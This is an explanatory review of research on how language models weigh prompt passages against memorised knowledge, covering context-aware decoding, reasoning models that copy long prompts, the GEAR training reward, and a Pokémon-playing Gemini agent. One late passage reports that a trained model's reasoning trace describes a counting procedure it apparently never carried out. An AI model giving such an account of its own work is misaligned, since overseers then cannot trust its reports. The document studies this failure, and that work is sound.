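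In older work, models answered from memory much more often. Jeripity Venkata contrasts tests by Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept their memorized answer about 47% of the time, with a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, in which they gave the prompt's answer about 96% of the time. He attributes the gap to the quality of the passages. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another, which made the passages incoherent because the remaining text still described the original. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. This explanation is plausible, but he didn't vary the passages' coherence in his own experiment, and the two studies also used different models.

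Even irrelevant text can stop a model from giving an answer it knows. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded a learned answer in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained other text, relevant or not. He gives the example of asking who directed *The Dark Knight* after a passage about medieval poetry. Mistral and Llama also scored low when Fu and colleagues gave them unrelated text, which is consistent with this finding.

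Sun and colleagues found that a conflict between the passage and a model's memory hurts performance more when the task needs more knowledge. The conflict hardly mattered when the model only had to extract a sentence from the passage, and some models did slightly better with absurd passages, perhaps because the false claim stood out. Performance fell on tasks that needed paraphrase or inference, even when the instructions said to use only the passage. It also fell on tasks that called for memory, though absurd passages did less harm there than plausible ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these tasks was 71.8% with absurd passages, more than twice its accuracy with plausible contradictions.

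This helps explain why GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on passage-only tasks, while Jeripity Venkata's five models almost always followed the document when told to. His document was a single sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", and the question asked who directed *Supercock*, so the model only had to extract the name. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, made the model write an explanation before choosing one of four answers, and kept only facts that the model firmly believed. Their biggest drop also came from absurd claims, which are easier to doubt than the wrong director's name.

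Sun and colleagues also found that GPT-4o fell back on knowledge from its training when grading other models' answers. In one example, the models were given a deliberately bad passage that recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether one can treat a toothache without seeing a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes". Another model repeated the passage's advice nearly word for word. GPT-4o marked this reply as incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its job was to compare the reply with the reference answer. In a sample of 50 replies, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than the humans agreed with each other.

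### Does a longer prompt favor memory?

Most of these results are compatible because they measure different things. Jeripity Venkata showed that current models readily accept a short statement placed right before the question, but did not vary the length of the prompt. Fu and colleagues showed that two older, small models use a passage slightly less often when it sits among tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens. In both studies, the models answered from the prompt rather than from memory most of the time.

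But the effect of length can't be separated from the content of the extra text. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted various kinds of text between a false statement about a capital city and the question, and found that some kinds made answers from memory more common while others made them less common. The table compares their results with those of Fu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues.

| Text added to the prompt | Source | Amount | Effect |
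|---|---|---|---|
| irrelevant text around a biography | Fu and colleagues | up to about 120,000 tokens | more answers from memory |
| unrelated prose about cell biology | Fouilhé and colleagues | 128 tokens | depends on the model |
| true statements about other capitals | Fouilhé and colleagues | up to 1,024 tokens | fewer answers from the prompt |
| a fluent passage supporting the false claim | Fouilhé and colleagues | about 120 tokens | more answers from the prompt in all 31 models |
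| extra copies of the false statement | Fouilhé and colleagues | 1 to 7 copies | more answers from the prompt |
| extra copies of the passage | Sun and colleagues | enough to match a longer explanation | better scores on passage-only tasks |

Adding 128 tokens of the biology text raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, but lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the smallest Ministral model. The text mentioned no countries or cities, so its meaning is unlikely to explain the difference. In Pythia, moving the false statement after the biology text, next to the question, cut the share from about 93% to 41%, whereas a simple bias toward the most recent text would have raised it.

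The wording of the question mattered at least as much. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital when the prompt used the form "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Changing a few words therefore had a much larger effect than the roughly 10-point difference that Fu and colleagues found with over 100,000 irrelevant tokens. The result from Fu and colleagues is still informative because they kept the question and the passage fixed. Fouilhé and colleagues used small models, plain text without chat formatting and answers of at most ten tokens, so the effect of wording may be smaller for users of commercial assistants.

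The shift in long prompts most likely happens because the model fails to find the passage more often. That would explain why some of Yi-34B's replies matched its closed-book answers and others had nothing to do with the question, and why extra copies of the passage, which are easier to find, gave good results. It would also mean that length itself doesn't strengthen memory. To tell whether the model missed the passage or found and rejected it, researchers would need to ask it to quote the relevant sentence before answering, or examine its internal workings, where some attention heads favor memory and others favor the context. Training could also affect which source a model uses, since *Information Abundance Paradox* (2026) finds that models trained with more relevant text in the prompt come to depend on it.

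None of these experiments tested a leading model of 2026 on a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens in which one passage contradicts the model's memory. In short prompts, models almost always answered from the passage, which suggests that such a model would use the passage if it found it. It would nearly always find the passage in a hidden-sentence test, but this is harder when the question shares few words with the passage.

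### Context-aware decoding

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes one remedy, context-aware decoding, which changes how the software chooses the next token without changing the model. At each step, the software runs the model once with the document and once without it. It then raises the scores of tokens that the document makes more likely and lowers the scores of tokens that the model favored without the document.

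For each candidate token, the software calculates

P(with) × (P(with) / P(without))^α

where P(with) is the token's probability when the document is in the prompt and P(without) is its probability when only the question is. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and at α = 0 the model behaves normally. Shi and colleagues also write the formula in terms of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

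softmax[(1 + α) × logit(with) − α × logit(without)]

Softmax is the standard conversion from scores to probabilities, so the two versions give the same result.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question of how many football World Cups Argentina have won. The document says that they won in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model LLaMA learned from older text and still answers "Two". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Two" and "Three" are the only candidates and that α is 1:

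| Next word | P(with) | P(without) | Calculation | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 60% | 90% | 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.9) = 0.4 | 20% |
| Three | 40% | 10% | 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1.6 | 80% |

The document had made "Three" four times as likely, but another answer was still more likely. The correction amplifies that increase enough to make "Three" the answer. With α at 0.5, "Three" would still be the most likely answer, at 62%.

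In the original results, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with the answers in the passages replaced by the method of Longpre and colleagues. Its score rose from 25.8% to 50.6% on MemoTrap, which asks for a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, such as "Better late than" followed by "early". Accuracy also rose on questions with unaltered passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%. The gains on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap grew with model size, which suggests that larger models of that period relied more on their memory.

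FLAN-T5, a model already trained to follow instructions, benefited much less. Its largest version improved from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap but lost three points on the ordinary questions, which it had been trained on. This was an early sign that the remedy would matter less for models that already followed the prompt.

*AdaCAD* (2024) found that a correction of fixed strength can turn a correct answer into a wrong one when the document and the model's memory hardly differ. *CoCoA* (2025) found that it can also be too weak when the conflict is subtle. Both papers proposed versions that adjust the strength at each token.

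The formula also takes no account of whether the document is true. If the correct answer in the table above were "Two" and the document wrongly said "Three", the calculation would be the same and the software would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, measured how often this matters. They first asked each model every question in three wordings without a document, to find out what it could answer from memory, and then supplied a right or a wrong passage. The table below gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for two of their four models, with 400 questions in each column. "Adaptive" is their own method.

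| Model and method | Only the passage is right | Only memory is right | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary decoding | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, context-aware | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, adaptive | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary decoding | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, context-aware | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, adaptive | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

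When the model's memory was right and the passage was wrong, context-aware decoding scored below 1% with all four models. Ordinary decoding scored only 1 to 5%, so there was little accuracy to lose. All the models named Paris as the capital of France when they had no passage, but given a passage that named Lyon, they answered "Lyon" with either decoding method.

The losses in the other two columns are more surprising, since the passage was right. In many of them, the model stopped too early or too late. With context-aware decoding, Qwen2.5 cut "Alexander Fleming" down to "Alexander". Llama 3, asked which country has the most pyramids, copied a whole sentence about Sudan from the passage, when exact scoring accepts only the name. So a remedy for parametric fallback can cause copying from context. Exact scoring exaggerates the damage, because the copied sentence did contain the right country.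 But on questions where only the passage was right, a more lenient score for Llama 3 also fell, from 70.8 to 41.1.

These results contradict the original ones less directly than they seem to. Shi and colleagues tested models that mostly ignored altered passages, so a strong push toward the passage did more good than harm. Jiang and colleagues tested newer models that already used a correct passage fairly well, and the same push, with α again at 1, was too strong.

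Shi and colleagues note that the correction does nothing if the document leaves the token probabilities unchanged. This is a weakness in long prompts, where a model may overlook the relevant paragraph among thousands of distractors. Its probabilities for the right answer will then be about the same with and without the documents, leaving no useful difference to amplify. The method can therefore probably help only when the model has found the evidence but given it too little weight. It also needs access to the token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

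The adaptive method from Jiang and colleagues can shift the model's answers toward either the passage or memory. At each token, it compares the highest probability the model assigns with the passage and without it. If the model is more confident with the passage, the method shifts further toward the passage, and otherwise it shifts back toward memory. The shift is larger when the two sets of probabilities differ more. This raised accuracy to between 16% and 33% on questions where only memory was right. On questions where only the passage was right, accuracy fell by two to four points for three of the four models.

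The adaptive method still failed on at least two thirds of the questions that memory could have answered, and it uses the model's confidence to judge which answer is correct. In the World Cup example, the model's top probability is 60% with the document and 90% without it, so the method would give more weight to memory and keep the outdated answer, "Two".

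## Reasoning models that transcribe the prompt instead of solving the problem

Reasoning models can fill much of their reasoning traces with text copied from the prompt. Fang and colleagues at Peking University and Alibaba found that all seven models they tested copied more as the prompt grew, and that attempts with very heavy copying almost always failed. Copying is harder to judge in a reasoning trace than in an answer, though, because a model may quote a fact in order to use it.

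### Arithmetic problems with misleading extra facts

The prompts came from a program that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote for *GSM-Infinite*, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems of any length. The program generates a network of quantities, some of which depend on others, then turns it into sentences about animals in zoos, teachers in schools or awards at film festivals. In a small problem, the East Zoo might have four lions and twice as many bears as lions, and the model must find the total number of animals. This takes one multiplication and one addition, though the addition is only implied. The benchmark measures difficulty by the number of operations.

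To lengthen the prompt, the program adds quantities that depend on those in the solution but don't affect the answer. For example, it might add that the West Zoo has three more bears than the East Zoo has lions. Zhou and colleagues tried to pick out the relevant sentences with a search tool. It worked well on RULER's variable-tracking task, where the filler is plainly irrelevant, but it couldn't separate evidence from distractors in GSM-Infinite. The ten models they tested on long prompts all got worse between 8K and 32K tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about a third of its score and DeepSeek-V3 lost about two thirds.

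Fang and colleagues used problems with 10 to 20 operations and prompts of 8k, 16k, 32k and 64k tokens. Because the program records which sentences the solution needs, they could measure how much a model copied and whether any of it was relevant.

### How much the models copied

The formula for the overlap rate is

Overlapₙ = matches / (m − n + 1)

where m is the number of tokens in the trace and n is the length of the sequences compared. A trace of m tokens contains m − n + 1 sequences of length n, and a match is one that occurs anywhere in the prompt. If a model copies the same sentence five times, all five copies count.

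For example, suppose each word is one token and the prompt contains "The East Zoo has four lions." The model writes ten words: "East Zoo has four lions, so it has eight bears." With n = 3 there are 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 sequences. Three of them occur in the prompt ("East Zoo has", "Zoo has four" and "has four lions"), so the overlap rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. With n = 10 the only sequence is the whole sentence, which does not occur in the prompt, so the rate is 0%.

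Fang and colleagues counted three-token sequences copied from the prompt to measure the total amount of copying, and ten-token sequences to find long copied passages. At 8k tokens, the three-token rate ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. Between 8k and 64k, it rose from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. At 64k, 52.7% of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's traces were copied from the prompt. The other models tested were DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, QwQ-32B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

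The growth in copying as prompts get longer is more informative than the amount of copying at any one length. Some quantities in GSM-Infinite have names as long as "average number of newborn children per adult penguin in South Zoo". That name contains two ten-word sequences, so a model that only names the quantity will be counted as copying. Fang and colleagues treat ten-token matches as unambiguous signs of deliberate transcription, which seems too strong for text like this. A longer prompt also contains more phrases that a trace can match by chance. But long names and chance matches probably can't explain an increase as large as that of Qwen-3.5-Plus.

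The low figures for Claude may not describe its actual reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* says that users receive a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model. An earlier version, *Building with extended thinking*, says that customers who need the full traces of Claude 4 models must ask the sales team. Fang and colleagues don't discuss this. If they measured summaries, Claude may have copied far more than 29.7%, since a summary would presumably leave out most of the transcribed text.

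Longer prompts do not always lead to more copying. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) placed math and science problems after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, and the models' reasoning traces became shorter. On hard science questions, the average trace of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. In the traces the researchers read from Qwen3-32B, the model only remarked briefly that the extract was irrelevant. Most of what it cut was the checking it normally did after reaching a first answer. So models don't transcribe long text merely because it is in the prompt. They probably copy so much of GSM-Infinite because every distractor in it looks as if it might matter.

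### Does copying cause the errors?

The link with failure is clearest for DeepSeek-V3.2 at 64k tokens. Fang and colleagues sorted its traces by ten-token overlap and by the number of operations in the problem. The table sums their counts across seven difficulty levels, from 10 to 20 operations.

| Ten-token overlap | Traces | Correct | Accuracy | Lowest and highest accuracy at any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
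| below 20% | 208 | 115 | 55% | 38.9%, 62.5% |
| 20% to 40% | 721 | 462 | 64% | 46.6%, 69.0% |
| 40% to 60% | 105 | 12 | 11% | 6.2%, 25.0% |
| 60% or more | 16 | 0 | 0% | 0%, 0% |

The traces averaged about 21,000 tokens at overlap rates below 40% and over 58,000 in the highest group.

Hard problems might cause both more copying and more errors, so Fang and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty, measured as the number of operations. Accuracy dropped sharply above 40% overlap at every level, so the number of operations doesn't explain the pattern. The evidence that accuracy falls further, from 11% to 0%, is weak because the group with the highest overlap has at most five traces at any level and none at one level.

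Problems with the same number of operations can differ in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that most models do worse when they must work backward, for instance from the total number of animals in a zoo to the number of lions. Such problems could also lead to more copying.

Moderate copying did not visibly reduce accuracy, which was higher at 20% to 40% overlap than below 20%, both overall and at six of the seven levels. Only 109 of the 461 wrong answers came from traces with heavy copying (40% overlap or more). If those traces had been as accurate as the rest, total accuracy would have risen from 56% to 62%.

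Some of the drop probably comes from traces that reached the token limit before giving an answer, which count as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. Fang and colleagues report that this happened to most high-overlap traces from Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They don't give the limit for DeepSeek-V3.2, but Google Cloud caps that model's output at 65,536 tokens. If a similar cap applied, many traces in a group that averages over 58,000 tokens would have reached it. In *LEAPS* (2026), a test of pattern learning and state tracking in long prompts, many reasoning models, especially Qwen models, also used up their 16,000-token allowance on some tasks without answering.

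### Models that get stuck and repeat themselves

A model may also copy because it is already stuck. Research on loops, in which a reasoning model keeps repeating its own text, gives some support to this view.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition math problems to several open models, using greedy decoding. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. The small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the harder problems and 13% of those to the easier ones. In one case, they stopped it just before a loop began and had QwQ-32B, the larger model whose traces it was trained on, continue the text. QwQ-32B made progress, so the earlier text had not made a loop inevitable.

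Their explanation is that restating a known fact is easy to learn, while the next useful step is often hard. Suppose the training examples take the useful step 70% of the time and restate a fact 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the useful step from four other plausible ones will divide the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Restating a fact is then the most likely choice at 30%, so a model that always takes the most likely choice will keep restating facts. In general, if training examples restate a fact with probability p and the model can't tell n plausible steps apart, the useful step has a probability of (1 − p)/n.

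Choosing tokens more randomly made loops much rarer, but the small models still wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues conclude that randomness helps a model escape loops, but the model still hasn't learned the missing step. They didn't study copying from long prompts, but copying the next sentence could be a similarly easy option for a model that can't identify the sentence it needs.

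Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, also found that models get stuck before they loop. They collected 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning switched on looped on 4.7% of them, and the small open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62.0%. When models looped on whole sentences, they first restated the same ideas in different words, with many sentences starting "But" or "Wait", and only later repeated themselves exactly. During the loop, models attended mainly to the first tokens of the context and to the most recent text. Once the recent text became repetitive, they kept continuing it.

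So a model that gets stuck can start repeating itself, which can then keep it stuck. If copying from the prompt works the same way, preventing the copying would save tokens but wouldn't by itself show the model which facts to use.

### Copying the relevant sentences

Fang and colleagues next compared copying from the evidence, meaning the sentences that the solution needs, with copying from the distractors. Their grounding ratio is

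r = Overlap₁₀(evidence) / Overlap₁₀(distractors)

where each overlap rate counts only matches with that part of the prompt. Suppose two traces each copy 16% of their ten-token sequences. If one takes 12% from the evidence and 4% from the distractors, its ratio is 3. If the other takes 4% from the evidence and 12% from the distractors, its ratio is 0.33, although it copied just as much.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and five of the six other models had clearly higher ratios for correct answers than for wrong ones. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, whose overlap rate was below 20% in 94% of traces, leaving little copied text to compare. Its traces also didn't get longer as copying increased. Both results could reflect the summaries.

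This suggests that what a model copies matters more than how much it copies. But a high ratio may also result from success. A model that has found the right sentences will quote them as it calculates and then stop, while one that hasn't found them may keep searching through the distractors.

Separate evidence suggests that selective copying helps. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 short records, such as scores for different cities, in a long passage and asked models how many there were. They compared 12 pairs of models or settings, with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the models attended to all the records at once and produced a rough total. With reasoning, they listed the records one by one, and some attention heads focused on the next record just before the model wrote it down. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28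 to 63 percentage points.

In these traces, each copied record moved the count forward by one. Measurements of Qwen3-8B's internal state support this. Shan and colleagues could use the state after each listed record to identify, 98% of the time, how many records the model had listed. When the model read the records without reasoning, they could identify its position in the sequence only 46% of the time.

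Listing records is less reliable in long prompts because every step can fail. If a model misses each record with probability γ, it gets all N records right with a probability of about (1 − γ)^N. With γ at 2%, that is 82% for 10 records and 67% for 20. Fang and colleagues used problems that needed 10 to 20 operations, so small errors in finding the evidence could add up in a similar way.

### Rewarding evidence and penalizing distractors

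Fang and colleagues then trained models to copy more selectively. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. Their reward, called GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward), is

R = accuracy + α × Overlap₃(evidence) − β × Overlap₃(distractors)

The accuracy term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term rewards quoting the evidence, with α = 0.1, and the third penalizes quoting distractors, with β = 0.3. Three-token sequences that occur in both parts of the prompt don't count toward the penalty. The table gives the rewards for four invented traces.

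| Trace | Evidence overlap | Distractor overlap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, selective copying | 30% | 10% | 1 + 0.03 − 0.03 = 1.00 |
| correct, broad copying | 10% | 60% | 1 + 0.01 − 0.18 = 0.83 |
| wrong, no copying | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| wrong, broad copying | 10% | 60% | 0.01 − 0.18 = −0.17 |

A correct answer always scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so copying can't outweigh accuracy. The overlap terms only affect how attempts with the same result rank against each other. They can still have a strong effect, because the training method, GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), compares eight attempts at each problem. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, their accuracy scores are the same, and the overlap terms determine which attempts training reinforces.

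The training set had 3,200 problems with prompts of 16k to 32k tokens. A thousand came from GSM-Infinite and another thousand from PhantomWiki, which generates encyclopedias about fictional people. The remaining 1,200 were questions about ordinary documents. Nobody had marked the evidence in these documents, so Fang and colleagues first chose one to three short passages from each, then had a language model write a question about them. They kept the question only if a model could answer it correctly from those passages alone. Other parts of the document could still support the answer, so the penalty may sometimes have discouraged quoting useful text.

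They trained three Qwen3.5 models for about 100 steps each, with a limit of 16k tokens per attempt. The table gives scores for the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, on five other benchmarks with prompts of up to 128k tokens. LongBench-v2 tests understanding of long documents, BrowseComp-LC tests question answering over collections of web pages, and AA-LCR tests reasoning over long texts.

| Training | RULER | LongBench-v2 | BrowseComp-LC | GraphWalks | AA-LCR | Average |
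|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of this training | 54.9 | 49.8 | 54.0 | 80.5 | 57.0 | 59.2 |
| accuracy only | 84.1 | 52.2 | 69.5 | 86.0 | 59.0 | 70.2 |
| accuracy and evidence reward | 79.6 | 52.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| full GEAR reward | 90.8 | 54.7 | 71.7 | 88.8 | 68.0 | 74.8 |

Most of the improvement came from accuracy-only training, which added 11.0 points. The full reward added another 4.6, about two fifths of which came from AA-LCR. It added 2.1 and 2.8 points for the two larger models. All three models gained more at 128k than at 32k, although none had trained on prompts longer than 32k.

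Adding only the evidence reward lowered the average by 8.3 points, mostly because of lower scores on GraphWalks and BrowseComp-LC. Fang and colleagues explain that this reward encourages a model to copy everything, since a copy of the whole prompt includes the evidence. Their formula doesn't quite support this, because it divides by the length of the trace. If the evidence makes up 2% of a prompt, copying the whole prompt gives an evidence overlap of about 2%, which earns a reward of only 0.002. A trace that only repeats one relevant sentence earns nearly the full 0.1. The model may therefore have learned to quote the evidence repeatedly, or to quote distractors that share short phrases with it.

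Using the penalty alone also lowered scores. Fang and colleagues tested this only with Qwen3.5-9B at 32k tokens, where the average was 72.0, compared with 78.5 for accuracy-only training and 81.3 for the full reward. BrowseComp-LC fell the most, from 77.7 to 65.8, while LongBench-v2 hardly changed. A model that can't yet tell evidence from distractors can avoid the penalty by quoting less of everything, including the facts it needs.

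The balance between the reward and the penalty also matters. The average at 32k was 78.4 with both weights at 0.1 and 78.6 with both at 0.3, so neither setting clearly improved on accuracy-only training. Only the two settings with a penalty weight at least three times the reward weight did. Fang and colleagues compared the settings on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so the advantage of the best setting may be slightly exaggerated.

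If copying were a main cause of errors, scores should rise as copying falls. The table compares copying rates and scores for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 32k tokens. "Copied" is the three-token overlap rate, and "Length" is the average number of tokens in a trace.

| Training | RULER score | Copied | Length | LongBench-v2 score | Copied | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of this training | 81.4 | 36.9% | 4,290 | 61.3 | 24.9% | 5,657 |
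| accuracy only | 93.1 | 35.7% | 2,808 | 60.4 | 27.2% | 4,677 |
| accuracy and evidence reward | 90.7 | 36.6% | 5,727 | 62.1 | 28.5% | 6,833 |
| full GEAR reward | 96.2 | 27.0% | 2,066 | 61.3 | 22.6% | 3,989 |

On RULER, accuracy-only training raised the score by 11.7 points while copying barely changed. The full reward then cut copying by about nine points, and the score rose by another 3.1. On LongBench-v2, the highest-scoring model also copied the most, although the differences are small. Selective copying may well help on RULER, but a model's score can evidently rise a lot without a drop in copying, and a drop in copying doesn't always raise the score.

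The full reward also shortened traces in which copying wasn't the problem. On one LongBench-v2 question about two research papers, a model without the extra training found the right option early. It then expressed doubt 15 times, usually starting with "Wait", and chose a wrong option after 14,855 tokens. The version trained with GEAR gave the right answer in 5,072 tokens.

### One word-counting question, three traces

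Fang and colleagues use a question from RULER's frequent-words task, which asks for the three most frequent words, to illustrate the effect of training. The prompt was about 32,000 tokens long, and each model could write up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning. The correct answer was "hldjac", "rufrpd" and "ubpnvh".

The original model generated a plan to list and count the words, then copied thousands of words from the prompt until it ran out of tokens, without giving an answer. Its overlap rate was 97.6%. Copying the whole text could never have worked, because the text was about twice as long as the model's output limit.

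After accuracy-only training, the model made a plan and listed likely candidates, starting with the three correct words. From about token 800 it wrote "hldjac" over and over until it, too, ran out of tokens. The overlap rate was 0% because the prompt never repeats the word in that way. A low overlap rate doesn't rule out copying from context, because the context includes the model's own earlier output.

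The model trained with GEAR answered correctly in 2,920 tokens, with an overlap rate of 0.6%. Its trace lists four steps: remove the dots, count each word, sort the words by frequency, and pick the top three. The trace ends with a statement that the three words are correct, followed by the answer.

The published excerpt shows no counting. By RULER's formula, the three correct words together occur about 2,575 times in a text of 10,000 words. Even a tally with one token per occurrence would fill most of a 2,920-token trace. Fang and colleagues describe the part they left out as scanning and estimating.

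A model is unlikely to count exactly without writing a tally. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. The median length beyond which a model gave the wrong number more often than the right one was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Turning on reasoning did not change the median for the 77 models that could run with or without it. Identical items are a special case because a model can't note which one it has reached, whereas RULER's words appear among other words. But those limits are far below the roughly 1,500 occurrences of RULER's most common word.

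The task doesn't require exact counts, however. The words' frequencies differ enough that a rough estimate may be sufficient. Shan and colleagues found that models without reasoning form such an estimate by attending to many places at once. The model trained with GEAR may have done the same and then described a procedure it hadn't carried out.

A reasoning trace doesn't show when the model settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the written reasoning of nine open models with internal signs of which answer they favored. The most common mismatch was a trace that continued after the model had settled on an answer.

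The two failed traces also suggest that finding the words was easy. The three correct words come first in the original model's list and among the candidates the model named after accuracy-only training. They may have stood out, or they may have been the first three words in the text, in which case a model could have answered correctly without knowing how often they appeared. Rearranging the text so that rarer words came first would test the second possibility. Also asking for the number of occurrences would show whether the model had counted.

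## A game-playing agent that repeated old moves and recalled the wrong game

An agent is a language model that acts step by step, for example by pressing buttons in a game, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Its context grows with every step, and much of the new text records its own behavior. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) describes an agent called Gemini Plays Pokémon, which showed both copying from context and parametric fallback in spring 2025. When its history got very long, it tended to repeat old moves. It also spent many hours looking for an object that exists only in a later version of the game.

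Joel Zhang, a developer who doesn't work for Google, built the agent and streamed its progress online. It played *Pokémon Blue*, a Game Boy game in which the player explores a region, trains creatures called Pokémon and must win a long series of battles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble reading the screen, so Zhang's harness, the software that connects the model to the game, gave it information from the game's memory as text. Zhang removed the images for one part of the game, and the agent played about as well without them, so most of its mistakes were probably in using text.

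The harness also controlled what stayed in the context:

| Part of the context | When it changed |
|---|---|
| list of recent actions | grew every turn, cleared every 100 turns |
| summaries of the cleared actions | one added every 100 turns, all compressed every 1,000 |
| three main goals and several smaller ones | whenever the model revised them |
| criticism from a second copy of Gemini | every 25 turns |
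| text map of the explored areas | as the agent explored |

The agent could call on other copies of Gemini with specialized prompts for mazes and boulder puzzles. It finished the game in 813 hours on its first run, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. A second run with an unchanging harness took 406.5 hours.

### Repeating old moves

Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The Gemini Team call this observation anecdotal and don't count the repeated moves. They also don't say which version of the harness the agent was using. If the harness already cleared the actions every 100 turns, the actions alone could have reached 100,000 tokens only if each turn added about 1,000. An earlier version may have kept more.

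This resembles how Yi-34B copied its worked example in the word-counting test. In both cases, the context contains a finished answer in the right format, after a lead-in much like the current one. Continuing that pattern is easier than working out a new answer.

But copying the answer to a worked example is almost always wrong because the example belongs to a different problem. An agent's history comes from the same game, so repeating a move is often right. Pressing the same button advances a conversation, and a route that worked once will usually work again. A high overlap rate would therefore be weak evidence that the agent was stuck. Each repeated move also adds to the history, so an agent that has walked into the same wall five times has five precedents for doing it again, whereas a model that copies a worked example still has only one example in its prompt. Duan and colleagues found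 a similar effect in reasoning traces, where repetitive text kept models repeating themselves.

The agent may have repeated moves for a simpler reason than copying. If a move has no effect, the game stays in the same state, and a model that gets the same information will probably choose the same move even if it ignores its history. One could test this by saving the game where the agent is stuck, then restarting it with and without the record of past moves. If the agent repeated itself only with the record, copying would be the likely cause.

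The puzzle-solving copies of Gemini provide some indirect evidence that the content of the history mattered. The route-finding copy also often worked with more than 100,000 tokens, yet it found new paths of up to 50 moves, and in extreme cases 150. Its prompt presumably contained the map and the problem but few failed attempts. In one maze, the right staircase looked close but could only be reached by a long detour. The agent had trouble with layouts like this, but the route-finding copy solved the maze on the first try. The Gemini Team add that this works only if the context isn't too long, so length probably matters too.

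They conclude that planning over a long context is a different skill from finding facts in it. Their test results make the contrast less clear, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also got worse at finding facts as prompts got longer. When it had to pick out one passage among several similar ones, it scored 58.0% with prompts of up to 128K tokens and 16.4% at a million. The agent may have repeated old moves partly because it couldn't find the facts it needed for a new plan.

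### The search for the Tea

In *Pokémon Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the remakes, *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, the guard wants an item called Tea, which the original games don't contain. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly concluded several times that it needed the Tea, and spent many hours searching for it or trying to give it to the guard.

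This is parametric fallback, but in a harder setting than the tests with planted contradictions. The model recalled something true about a very similar game, much as Mistral could recall a real Wang Nan who was not the one in the passage. As far as the report shows, nothing in the prompt stated that the Tea didn't exist. The main evidence that it didn't exist was the agent's repeated failure to find it, which could also have meant that the agent was looking in the wrong place.

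In the second run, the prompt told the model to play as someone completely new to the game and to ignore what it knew about events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. The Gemini Team report that this worked at least in part, since the agent avoided several false memories from other games. They also suspect that it kept the agent from using helpful knowledge at a few critical points. The second run took half as long as the first, but the instruction may not be the reason, because Zhang had finished the harness by then and was using a newer version of the model.

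Memory can help in such a well-known game. Bradshaw (2026), in *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, a post written mostly by a friend, follows Anthropic's Claude models through *Pokémon Red*, the sister version of *Blue*. According to the post, the first Gemini run got much further than an early Claude simply because Gemini remembered that the way out of one city was past a tree the player can cut down. An instruction to ignore prior knowledge would rule out this fact along with the Tea. The Claude agent seems to have had such an instruction too, since *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a description of that project, reports that its prompt included a reminder to use its notes and not to trust its own knowledge.

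### How a wrong goal stays in the context

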